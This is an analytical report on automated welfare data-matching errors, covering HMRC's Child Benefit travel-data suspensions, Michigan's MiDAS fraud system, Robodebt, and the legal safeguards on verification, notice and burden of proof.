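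The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death or an enquiry already under way. Experienced compliance staff then checked the other 4,183 against records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax. They removed 527 people who appeared to have had a UK job during or after the supposed absence. The check takes some judgement, because PAYE also covers occupational pensions, and a company director can be on a UK payroll while living elsewhere.

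HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and immediately suspended their payments. It asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK, and ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply. At first it also invited claimants to telephone interviews, but few took part and HMRC stopped offering the interviews.

HMRC found 2,245 claimants ineligible, or 61% of those it had enquired into, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments, and that the full programme would save about £14 for every £1 spent, when government usually expects at least £3. The National Audit Office says the high proportion of ineligible claims confirmed HMRC's rationale for suspending payments immediately. But the results also mean that HMRC had suspended payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them, or 39% of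 the total.

### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC made two changes to the process before expanding it in August 2025, and a third happened without its knowledge. It brought in temporary staff because the experienced tax credits staff it had planned to use were not available in time. The PAYE check was too complicated for the temporary staff, so HMRC moved it from the start of the process to the end, after payments had stopped.

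HMRC also lengthened the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. Some of them could still be entitled under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new letter had 14 pages and more than 70 questions. HMRC sent it to everyone who had travelled to those countries, whatever their nationality, without testing it first. Operations, analysis and policy staff had agreed both changes at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment.

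The third change was that the Home Office looked for absences over the previous five years, instead of the previous 12 months as in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had started. It told the National Audit Office that nothing had seemed wrong because the Home Office was still matching claimants at a consistent rate. But that rate measures only how many people an agency flags, so it could stay the same even if more of them were innocent.

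Using a five-year window, HMRC opened enquiries about some absences that had ended before the child was born. It could have found those cases by comparing the date the absence ended with the child's date of birth, which was in its own files.

### From 268 enquiries a week to 5,240

HMRC began with a few hundred enquiries a week. It opened 268 in the week beginning 8 September, 1,438 the next week, and 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October. It suspended each claimant's payments at the same time as it wrote to them. By the end of October, when it stopped opening new cases, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Another 14,666 matches that had passed its remaining initial checks were still waiting.

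HMRC realised something was wrong in mid-October, when calls from claimants increased and MPs and journalists began asking questions. It had not detected the problem from its complaint figures, which covered all Child Benefit compliance work and did not rise.

HMRC then trained the temporary staff to do a simplified PAYE check and applied it to the suspended cases. By mid-November it had automatically restored payments to 5,327 people. Others could now confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK instead of sending documents, and HMRC gave claimants four more weeks to provide evidence. It backdated the payments it restored. About three-quarters of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour were complete by mid-November, and 93% by the end of December, which left around 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year. HMRC could not say how long an average family had gone without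 payment.

### What the percentages measure

The National Audit Office compared the results of the pilot and the rollout as they stood in April 2026. The last row of the table is calculated from its figures.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
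| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Ineligible, as a share of cases left after the PAYE check | 61% | 49% |

Comparing HMRC's 61% for the pilot with the 38% for the rollout exaggerates the fall in the share of claimants who were ineligible. The pilot figure leaves out people whom the PAYE check had already removed, but the rollout figure includes such people because HMRC had opened enquiries into them before doing the check. Measured the same way, the share fell from 54% to 38% among all the matches investigated, or from 61% to 49% among the cases left after the PAYE check.

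That is still a large fall, and the timing of the PAYE check does not explain it, because each comparison treats those cases the same way in both periods. HMRC attributed the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the evidence threshold. HMRC also said the simplified PAYE check was less robust than the original and worked in claimants' favour.

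If HMRC is right, some people who had left the country kept their benefit after a telephone call. But the pilot could also have counted eligible people as ineligible because they did not send the papers its stricter rules required. The five-year window may have contributed too. The published figures cannot show how much of the fall came from each cause.

HMRC did not always have evidence that claimants had moved abroad when it found them ineligible. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that about 5,600 enquiries were still open in January 2026 because the claimants had not answered letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed these claimants to have left the country. HMRC's monthly counts are consistent with that account. In a letter to MPs on the Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that the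 number of ineligible claimants rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, while open enquiries fell from 10,000 to 500.

Not replying to a letter is better evidence here than it was under Robodebt, because someone who has emigrated is unlikely to receive a letter sent to their old UK address. But a family that has moved within the UK may not receive it either. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that around 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal. The National Audit Office's pilot figures seem to account for such reversals, since they include one from May 2026.

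HMRC's interim figures were unreliable as well. In an internal document obtained by The Detail, HMRC predicted that 64% of the rollout cases would prove ineligible. In December 2025, Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Child Benefit*, that 14,994 claimants had been confirmed as eligible by the end of November. Marks now puts that figure at 10,800. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed nearly all the cases and found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 (39% of closed cases) ineligible.

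### How a small error rate spoils a match

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly wrong, depends on three quantities. Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of all claimants who are ineligible. Let d be the detection rate, the share of ineligible claimants whom the match flags, and let f be the false-flag rate. Among all claimants, the share who are ineligible and flagged is p × d. The share who are eligible and flagged is (1 − p) × f. So

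precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The pilot used a random sample, so its results can be used to estimate the terms in the formula. HMRC found 2,245 ineligible claimants among 200,000, which makes pd about 1.12%. The match also flagged 1,938 eligible claimants (0.97% of the sample), of whom the PAYE check removed 527 and 1,411 were cleared later. Precision was therefore 1.12 / (1.12 + 0.97), or about 54%.

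Dividing the 1,938 by the number of eligible people in the sample, which was at most about 197,755, gives an estimated false-flag rate of 0.98%. This is consistent with HMRC's expectation that it would flag fewer than 1% of eligible recipients. Almost half of the matches were still wrong, because eligible claimants far outnumbered ineligible ones.

This calculation leaves out the 79 matches that HMRC removed at the start and takes HMRC's final decisions as correct, including those it made because people did not reply. It also treats everyone the match did not flag as eligible. This last assumption has little effect on the false-flag rate, which would be 0.99% even if another 2,000 people in the sample had moved abroad unnoticed. It would greatly affect the detection rate, which the pilot could not measure because HMRC did not investigate a sample of people without a flag.

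The formula also shows that lowering the false-flag rate would help most. If HMRC had halved that rate and found the same number of ineligible claimants, precision would have risen from 54% to about 70%. Adding ferry and rail data, or using PAYE to remove people with UK jobs, lowers the false-flag rate.

### An audit before the scale-up

HMRC could have discovered the problem in September by checking a random sample of its cases. The number of cases needed to estimate a share q to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is

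n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / e²

q is unknown in advance, but q(1 − q) is largest when q is 0.5, so using 0.5 gives a large enough sample whatever q turns out to be. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384.2, which rounds up to 385 cases. The same number is enough for a population of 20,000 or two million. For a population of 2,000, a standard correction reduces it to about 323.

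HMRC had opened 1,999 enquiries before it began to scale up on 15 September, according to the National Audit Office's weekly figures. That was about five times the 385 the audit required. If a sample of that size had shown 39% to be ineligible, the true share would probably have been between 34% and 44%, and HMRC would have known that its forecast of 64% was badly wrong. It opened nearly 21,800 more enquiries in the following weeks. If the overall rate applied to them, about 13,000 of those families were eligible.

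An audit like this works only if staff choose cases at random and settle all of them, because the cases that close first are not representative. In Marks's figures, ineligible claimants made up 19% of closed cases at the end of October, 8% in November and December, and 41% in February. Eligible families had good reason to reply quickly, and the PAYE check cleared thousands of cases at once, but HMRC took months to decide the cases of people who did not reply.

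Settling the 385 cases might have taken several weeks, since some claimants would have needed time to find documents. But staff able to do the PAYE check could have looked up all 385 in a few days without contacting anyone. At the rate later found across the rollout, about 86 would have had evidence of a UK job, which alone would have been enough reason to delay the expansion.

A national sample can still miss a severe problem in a small group. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible, or 90%. A random sample of 385 from the whole rollout would have included only about 13 of these claimants. HMRC knew before the rollout that travel within the British Isles left gaps in the data, so it had a reason to take a separate sample from Northern Ireland.

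### Whether to suspend payments first

Restoring the missing PAYE check, which critics focused on, would have prevented less than half of the suspensions of eligible claimants. The late check cleared 5,327 people, who would have kept their payments if HMRC had done it first. The other 8,829 eligible claimants would still have been suspended, because nothing HMRC looked at in advance showed that they lived in the UK. The split is approximate because, as Tomlinson (2026) acknowledged in *Child Benefit*, another written answer, HMRC could not completely separate claimants cleared by PAYE from those who sent evidence.

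PAYE also cannot help people who are self-employed or out of work, who make up most of the cases, according to The Detail. The National Audit Office's press notice says that "over 8000" eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. That number appears to exclude the people the PAYE check cleared, who had also lost their payments.

HMRC suspended payments first to stop paying people who had left the country, and because it expected the loss of money to make eligible claimants get in touch. An internal report gave "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility" as one effect of suspension, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Suspension probably does prompt eligible claimants to respond, but it withholds money they are entitled to.

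HMRC could instead write to families first and suspend payments only to those who have not replied after a month. Paying 9,010 ineligible families for one more month would cost roughly £1.5 million, assuming that HMRC recovered none of it. In 2026-27, Child Benefit is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Families on the benefit have an average of 1.7 children, so an average family receives about £40 a week, or £170 a month.

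HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout. This was less than half the £128 million it had expected for the first year, partly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or roughly three years of payments to an average family, so most of the savings must come from ending awards that would otherwise have continued for a long time. HMRC could have made nearly all of these savings after giving a month's notice. The £60 million is therefore a good argument for using travel data, but a weak one for suspending payments before making enquiries.

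The choice also depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let B be the loss from paying an ineligible family for another month, C the harm from suspending an eligible family, and q the probability that a flagged family is ineligible. Suspending first does more good than harm only if qB is greater than (1 − q)C, or

q > C / (B + C)

If suspending an eligible family does as much harm as a month's overpayment, the probability that a match is right must be over 50% to justify suspension. If it does twice as much harm, the probability must be over 67%. The pilot, at 61% after the PAYE check, meets the first threshold but not the second. The rollout, at 39% without an initial PAYE check, meets neither.

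C is hard to estimate. HMRC eventually repaid what it had withheld, so the harm came from going without the money for a time, collecting documents and, for some families, considerable distress. A well-off family might barely notice the missing payments, while another might fall behind on the rent, and HMRC could not tell the two apart from a flight record. HMRC has cited the small amount of compensation it paid as a sign of limited harm, but it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress. The cost of a month's overpayment is easier to estimate, and HMRC can reduce it by recovering the money, although this may be hard if the person now lives abroad.

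By the same reasoning, each action needs a different strength of evidence. Looking someone up in PAYE places no burden on the claimant, so even a weak flag justifies it. Sending a short letter needs somewhat better evidence, because an innocent person has to answer it. Suspending a payment needs much better evidence, and a determination that creates a debt needs stronger evidence still. In the first rollout, HMRC took these steps in the wrong order, suspending payments before checking PAYE.

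### The restart in March 2026

HMRC resumed the exercise in March 2026 and now checks PAYE before contacting anyone. It gives claimants at least a month to answer before it suspends payments, and another month after suspension to send evidence. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data. HMRC also removes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland, cases where the child was born after the absence, and people who had already opted out of receiving payments because of their income. It left out other travellers from Northern Ireland at first, but included them again from April because they were ineligible at a similar rate to the rest of the UK.

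The exercise began with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. HMRC raised the rate to 100 a week in late April and has since made the exercise part of its ordinary work. By 27 July, it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650 of them. Marks says almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout.

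That comparison makes the new process look more accurate than the figures justify. HMRC now removes people with UK jobs before it opens an enquiry, so the fair comparison is with the 49% left after the PAYE check in the first rollout. Compared with that figure, the enquiries are not yet clearly more precise, although far fewer eligible people should be receiving letters. The result may also change, because HMRC had closed only about one case in six. If, as before, people who do not reply take longest to process, the share found ineligible will rise.

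Marks also expects the programme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024, and HMRC was due to revise its estimate for the autumn 2026 Budget. HMRC is considering looking further back for absences again to make up some of the difference. It says it would exclude people whose absence came before their Child Benefit award and avoid investigating anyone twice over the same risk. Those safeguards would prevent some of the 2025 errors, but a longer search would still include more cancelled trips and unrecorded returns. HMRC could measure the effect by checking a random sample of the older matches before writing to any of the claimants.

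## Notice, evidence and the burden of proof before money is stopped or claimed back

When HMRC suspended Child Benefit before making enquiries, families had to show that they were entitled while going without the money. Under American law on data matching, the agency must investigate and hear from the claimant before it stops a payment or claims money back. It first verifies the match with independent evidence. It then tells the claimant what it has found and where the information came from, allows time for an answer, and decides on the whole record, including its own files and anything the claimant sends.

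A claimant can't usefully answer a vague letter. The letter Dana Hale received said only that the agency's information showed earnings of £640. If it had named the shop and the payment date, she could have explained in one sentence that this was late pay from her old job. That explanation would have helped her only if somebody read it before deciding.

### The 1988 Act on computer matching

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the law on federal agencies' files about individuals. Its main safeguard is paragraph (p) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 552a*. An agency may not suspend, end, reduce or finally deny a federal benefit, or take other adverse action, because of a match until it has independently verified the information, sent the person a notice that states its findings and explains how to contest them, and waited for the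 time to reply to run out.

That time is 30 days, unless the programme's own statute or regulations set a different period, which can be shorter. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, a set of questions and answers for state officials, confirms that a state law allowing seven days overrides the 30-day period.

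The Act defines verification as investigating and confirming the specific information behind the adverse action. The agency must confirm three facts where they apply: the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had access to it for their own use, and when they had it. The second fact matters for someone whose name is on an elderly parent's bank account only to pay the parent's bills. Robodebt assumed when people had received their income instead of confirming it. The Department of Labor adds that the confirmation must come from a different source, such as the employer or the claimant, and that checking against another database isn't enough.

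In 1990, Congress added an exception to the Act for data of proven accuracy. Every agency that takes part in matching must have a Data Integrity Board of senior officials, which can waive verification if the data are limited to the identity of people receiving a federal benefit from the agency that supplied the data and the amounts it paid them, and if there is a high degree of confidence that the data are accurate. An agency is a good source on its own payments, but wages, bank balances and travel records cannot qualify, however accurate they are. The waiver removes only the duty to verify, so the agency must still send the notice and wait. A separate exception allows earlier action if waiting might threaten public health or safety.

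Before any matching starts, the Act requires the two agencies to sign an agreement that covers how they will verify results, what they expect to save, and any assessments of how accurate the records are. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, and the board can renew it for one more year if nothing changes. An agency that supplies data must stop if it has reason to believe that the other agency is not verifying matches.

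### Programmes and data outside the Act

The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, and it covers only benefits that the federal government funds or administers, directly or through a state. It covers the special federal unemployment schemes for former service members and disaster victims, but not ordinary state unemployment insurance. States must still comply with the Act if they use the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of people who have started jobs, because the Department of Health and Human Services makes compliance a condition of access. A state that compares unemployment claims only with the wage reports it collects from employers uses no federal records, so the Act does not apply.

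Congress also excluded some matches that do involve federal records. These exclusions include several uses of tax data, such as certain programmes for seizing tax refunds, and matches by the Department of Health and Human Services or its inspector general to look for potential fraud, waste and abuse.

The Act's treatment of private data has to be inferred from its definitions. A comparison counts as a match only if at least one set of records is under a federal agency's control, so the Act does not cover a state agency that buys payroll histories from a company and compares them with its own files. If a federal agency buys the same data, the comparison might count as a match with "non-Federal records", but the duties to sign an agreement and verify the results do not appear to apply, because the Act defines the supplier of data as a federal agency or a state or local government. Commercial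 records can be as wrong as government ones, and nothing in the Act explains why claimants should have less protection from them.

### Information verified upon receipt

The federal rules for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (formerly food stamps) make a similar distinction between kinds of data. Information is "verified upon receipt" if it comes from the primary source and there is no reason to question it. The usual examples are the Social Security Administration's record of a pension it pays and a state's record of its own unemployment payments. A state can use these figures to change a household's food benefit without asking the household to confirm them, but it must still send notice of a cut.

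Employers' wage reports and tax data on interest or other unearned income do not count as verified when the state receives them. Before cutting the benefit, the state generally has to establish how much money was involved, whether the household had access to it, and what period it covered, as it does under the 1988 Act.

This is a sensible way to save work, since asking a pensioner to prove a payment that the government made would add very little. But a payer's record is conclusive only about the payment. If the matching software has attached another person's pension to the claimant, the decision will be wrong even though the amount is correct. That is a good reason to keep the notice even where verification is unnecessary.

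### Goldberg, Mathews and a suspended payment

The US Constitution also bars government from depriving a person of property without due process of law, which broadly means a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare in New York and held that officials had to offer a hearing before ending payments, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while contesting the decision. Officials had to tell the recipient their reasons, let the recipient speak and challenge adverse witnesses, and have an impartial person decide.

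Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* limited how far that reasoning went. The Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefit after a written procedure, with a full hearing only afterwards. His benefit did not depend on financial need, and the decision turned mostly on medical reports. To decide how much procedure is due, courts now weigh three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
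2. the risk of a wrongful decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

Suppose an agency suspends payments to 1,000 people on the day a wage match flags them. Each receives $300 every two weeks, and 400 of them are entitled to it. If the agency instead spent two weeks asking the claimants and their employers about the wages, it would clear 300 of the 400.

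The first factor weighs heavily if the benefit is means-tested, since $300 may be most of what the household has. For the second factor, the existing procedure is wrong 40% of the time, and asking first would prevent three-quarters of those errors. For the third, the agency would pay $180,000 to the 600 ineligible people during the two weeks. If it recovered half of that and the enquiries cost $30 each, asking first would cost it $120,000, or $400 for every wrongful suspension avoided.

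This arithmetic shows what the two sides would argue about, although courts don't do it. The agency could say that a family that gets its $300 back a month later has lost less than $400. The family could reply that it missed the rent. *Goldberg* largely settles the argument in the family's favor when people live on the benefit, while *Mathews* leaves agencies more room to suspend other benefits before a hearing.

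The balance is different for an old debt. The claimant may not be losing current income, but the government has little reason to hurry either, because it paid the money out long ago. It loses almost nothing by taking another month to ask the employer for payslips.

### How MiDAS treated silence as fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went wrong at almost every step with MiDAS, which made fraud findings without staff involvement from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. A case usually began when a former employer objected to someone's claim, or when software found a discrepancy between the person's benefit and the wages that employers had reported for the quarter.

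The agency paid benefit by the week, so MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13. Judge Alice Batchelder's partial dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) gives the example of a woman who claims benefit in January and earns $1,300 from a new job in March. MiDAS would assign $100 of earnings to every week of the quarter, including the January weeks when she had no work. Robodebt averaged income in the same way, but over a year instead of three months.

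MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud" or set out the evidence. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "no". It also asked why the claimant believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers, none of which was that the claimant had met the conditions.

| Response to the second question | What MiDAS did |
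|---|---|
| "I needed the money", someone else reported for me, or someone else filed my claim | Found fraud |
| No reply by the deadline | Found fraud |
| One of four answers about misunderstandings or how and when pay was reported | Found an overpayment, but not fraud |
| "Other" | Took the case out of the automatic process |

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that people had 10 days to reply if they used an online account and 14 if they used paper. The form did not warn them that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. A federal investigation later found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from people not replying.

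The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had given it better advice on some of this. They suggested that the software should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, and that the form should state clearly that it concerned fraud and what the penalties might be. The agency followed neither suggestion. But CSG also recommended spreading wages over the quarter if the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, and it wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

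After finding fraud, MiDAS sent three letters in separate envelopes. Two had the same title, and none mentioned the others. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. If the claimant did not appeal, the agency demanded the benefit back with interest at 1% a month and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. It seized the tax refunds of people who did not pay, and then part of their wages.

Many people did not know this was happening. MiDAS searched back six years, so it often sent notices to people who had long since found work and moved. The post office returned thousands of letters, and the agency did not follow them up. The notices gave a telephone number for more information, but state auditors found that staff left over 90% of the calls to it unanswered.

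Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer claimed that she had quit voluntarily, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She didn't reply, and a year later the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She said she learned the full amount from a credit report while preparing for bankruptcy. She also admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency could fairly say that it had told her to check her account, but the email did not mention fraud, and not opening it was not evidence of why she had left her job.

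Even claimants who had sent in the right information could lose. According to the newspaper report in Government Technology, MiDAS failed to read some records from the agency's old computer system, as well as documents that staff had scanned. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, but it went into a separate filing system that MiDAS couldn't read. Robert Kester accurately reported that he had quit his job, but the agency still found that he had committed fraud. Appeal judges reversed both findings. Judges had started to notice the problem by the spring of 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped the automatic decisions.

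### What the 93% error rate measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% reversal rate, comes from a state review of 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made automatically. The state reversed 20,965 of them. Courts credit the review to Michigan's Auditor General, but the agency describes it as part of its own work. The 93% rate applies only to the cases the state had reviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* puts the total number of fraud cases from the period at 53,633, so the reversals known at that point were 39% of all cases.

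It also does not mean that 93% of these people owed nothing. Someone who reported take-home pay instead of gross pay by mistake may have to return some benefit but has not committed fraud. One of Cahoo's fellow plaintiffs, Kristen Mendyk, accepted that she had reported her wages wrongly but told the court that she had not meant to. The agency had charged her about $32,700, of which the supposed overpayment was only $9,355. (She had earlier settled with the agency in her bankruptcy case by admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70, which shows how hard it can be to tell from the outcome of a case what actually happened.)

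The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases that the computer had identified but staff had played some part in. By May 2017 it had completed 14,454 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). IEEE Spectrum later reported final totals that divided the cases differently. By those totals, the agency had wrongly found fraud in 85% of 40,195 cases decided by the computer alone and in 44% of 22,589 cases with some human involvement. Overall, about 70% of the findings were wrong.

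The error rate was half as high when staff were involved, a large enough gap to suggest that they did some good. But they may not account for all of it, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and the cases they handled may have had better evidence from the start. Staff also sometimes applied the same rules as the software, including the rule that a person who did not reply had committed fraud.

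Of the agency's 6,872 reversals, 72% involved wages it had averaged over a quarter. It now reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often did not do. Some of these claimants may well have been working while they claimed, but the agency could not prove it. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5% the agency already had relevant information, received after the original decision. It found no overpayment at all in only 5% of the reversals. Most of the reversals therefore mean that the agency had not proved its case, which is a sufficient reason to withdraw an accusation of fraud.

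### The due-process rulings in Cahoo

Cahoo, Mendyk and others sued agency officials and contractors for violating their right to due process. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, refused to dismiss the due-process claim in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The plaintiffs had alleged that the agency ended people's benefits and seized their tax refunds without first giving them a meaningful chance to respond. The court held that, if this was true, the officials had violated a clearly established right to a hearing beforehand, even though a computer had made the decision.

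The court was taking the allegations as true at that stage. In 2021, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, the trial judge ruled that the questionnaires did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. He allowed the case to continue against two senior officials, Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey.

In 2023, the appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one and gave both officials immunity. The evidence had shown that none of the four remaining plaintiffs lost benefits they were receiving at the time. The agency had accused them of fraud in past periods, sent notices giving them 30 days to appeal, and taken money months or years later. *Goldberg* concerned people whose payments stopped, and the majority found no earlier case that clearly made the agency's procedure unlawful.

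The judges disagreed about when the agency had deprived the plaintiffs of property. The majority said it happened when the agency took the money. Batchelder said it happened when the agency issued the fraud finding, because the finding disqualified the person and imposed the penalty. In her view, proper notice and a hearing therefore had to come before the finding. Her view fits the facts of MiDAS better. A 30-day right to appeal does not protect someone who doesn't know about the decision, and the deadline had usually passed by the time the agency seized a tax refund. The majority agreed that the plaintiffs had a stronger argument about returned mail, but said that nobody had produced evidence linking the two officials to it.

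In its 2023 ruling on MiDAS, the court expressly left open whether the forms violated the Constitution, and the majority wrote that it "does not make sense" to let a computer program make findings about a claimant's intent. The court also stood by its 2019 ruling on stopping benefits without a hearing. Together, the rulings leave people who are currently receiving benefits in a stronger position than people whom an agency pursues over past payments. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that *Bauserman*, a separate class action in the Michigan courts, ended in a $20 million settlement.

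### The federal guidance of 2015

By August 2015, Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, and a colleague had sent the federal Department of Labor a report on Michigan's automated unemployment system. Gray told Michigan Public, in *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*, that some people first learned they had been accused of fraud when the state took their wages or tax refund. In September the department warned Michigan that an automated system may not make fraud decisions. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had found no such rule in the federal manuals, although the agency had already switched off automated fraud decisions.

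The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16*, sent to every state on 1 October 2015, tells states to verify matches independently, contact the claimant, and allow a reasonable time for an answer before deciding that there was an overpayment. If the claimant's account conflicts with other information, the state must describe the conflict and let the claimant rebut it. The written decision must give the facts, the reasons, the legal basis, the possible penalties and the way to appeal. States may not begin recovering money until they have made that decision.

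The department based these duties on the general law that governs its grants to states, so they apply to all matches in unemployment insurance, including those outside the 1988 Act. The department still lists the letter as active. The letter also limits how long states can suspend payments already under way. If a match raises a question about eligibility on a Tuesday, the state must normally make the payment unless it decides by the end of the following week that the person is ineligible.

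Staff must make every fraud decision, because fraud involves judging a person's credibility and intent. The later questions and answers allow software to decide that there was a non-fraud overpayment only if the state gave the claimant proper notice and received no answer, and has enough information from the employer or another party to establish the overpayment for the particular week.

They also restrict wage averaging. A state must ask both the employer and the claimant for weekly figures. If neither provides them, a quarterly total is not enough. The state can spread earnings over a pay period of up to a month if it has tried again to get the weekly figures, but it must tell the claimant and give them a chance to reply. It can also work out weekly pay from an annual salary if it knows when the person started and whether they worked full-time. Spreading a month's pay can still put earnings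 in the wrong week, as apportioning a payslip can, but only within that month.

### Who has to prove a debt

Terry Carney, an Australian law professor who also decided social security appeals as a tribunal member, argued that Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by treating an averaged income figure as correct until the recipient produced better evidence. In his view, the department had to establish that a debt existed before it could demand payment, and if the evidence left a person's fortnightly income unknown, there was no debt to recover.

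The department argued that recipients had always had to report their income and were the ones with the payslips and bank statements. This argument has some merit, because a claimant can often settle the question with one document, while an agency may have to write to several employers.

But a recipient who had a payslip five years ago may not have it today. Australian employers must keep pay records for seven years, so the employer was often more likely than the recipient to have an old payslip, and the department had the power to demand it. The argument about convenience also doesn't settle what should happen if nobody can find the records. Carney gives the better answer, which is that the agency should lose if the facts remain unknown, because it is asserting the debt and wants to take the money.

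Distinguishing a duty to answer questions from a duty to disprove a debt resolves much of the disagreement. An agency can reasonably require claimants to answer relevant questions and stop current payments to those who refuse. The Department of Labor permits this if the state has warned the person of the consequences, allowed time to reply and issued a decision that the person can appeal. Payments can resume once the person responds. But the department says that silence alone does not show that the state overpaid the person in earlier weeks, so the state needs evidence about those weeks.

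If Dana ignored the agency's letter, that might justify pausing her next £300, but it would not show that she had worked between 8 and 21 March. If the shop then supplied a timesheet with shifts on those days, the agency would have evidence that it would be fair to expect Dana to explain. She might say that someone else had used her name, and the agency would have to weigh that against the timesheet. Responding to good evidence is an ordinary part of any dispute, but Carney objected to making people respond when the agency had no evidence of what they had earned in the fortnight.

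The burden of proof also depends on what the person is asking for. Someone who makes a new claim normally has to show that they qualify, because they are asking the agency to pay. The burden for a current award falls between those for a new claim and an old debt. HMRC can fairly ask a Child Benefit claimant to confirm that they still live in the UK, but to recover three years of payments, it needs evidence of where they lived during those years.

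### Bank flags under the UK's 2025 Act

The UK will face the same questions with bank data. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 allows DWP to require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit. The bank passes on details of the account and its holder, but not a list of transactions, which DWP can use to help identify incorrect payments. While the bill was before Parliament, ministers said that a bank flag would not itself be evidence of wrongdoing, and that a member of staff would look into the case before making any decision about the benefit.

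That restriction is necessary because a balance alone does not show whether someone has too much capital. An account holding £17,000 might include a partner's or parent's money, or compensation for an injury, which the Universal Credit rules ignore for a year. The bank can confirm the amount but often cannot tell whose money it is, so DWP will usually have to ask the claimant. If the claimant doesn't reply, DWP may have grounds to suspend the current award. But to claim back last year's payments, it would need evidence of what the claimant owned then, such as old statements.

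## Making the official's review a real check

Ministers have promised that a member of staff will look into each bank flag. This protects claimants only if that official can find out when a flag is wrong and is free to act on that finding.

In Dana Hale's case, the official needs the reason for the flag, the payroll entry, and evidence from outside the payroll, such as a timesheet or Dana's own account. The official also needs time to gather these and enough skill to notice that the date of payment may not be the date of the work.

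An official who notices an error must also have the authority to close the case, and must not suffer for using it. Managers can discourage rejections without forbidding them, through practices such as setting targets for overpayments found or requiring a written justification only when staff reject a flag. If any one of these conditions is missing, the others can be worthless. For example, an official with full authority and plenty of time can do little but agree if the screen shows only the flag.

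### How many errors a review removes

Suppose a match produces 1,000 flags, of which 600 are wrong. If the agency acts on all of them, it makes 600 wrongful determinations. A reviewer who catches half the wrong flags leaves 300 wrongful determinations out of 700, or 43%. A reviewer who catches 90% leaves 60 out of 460, or 13%.

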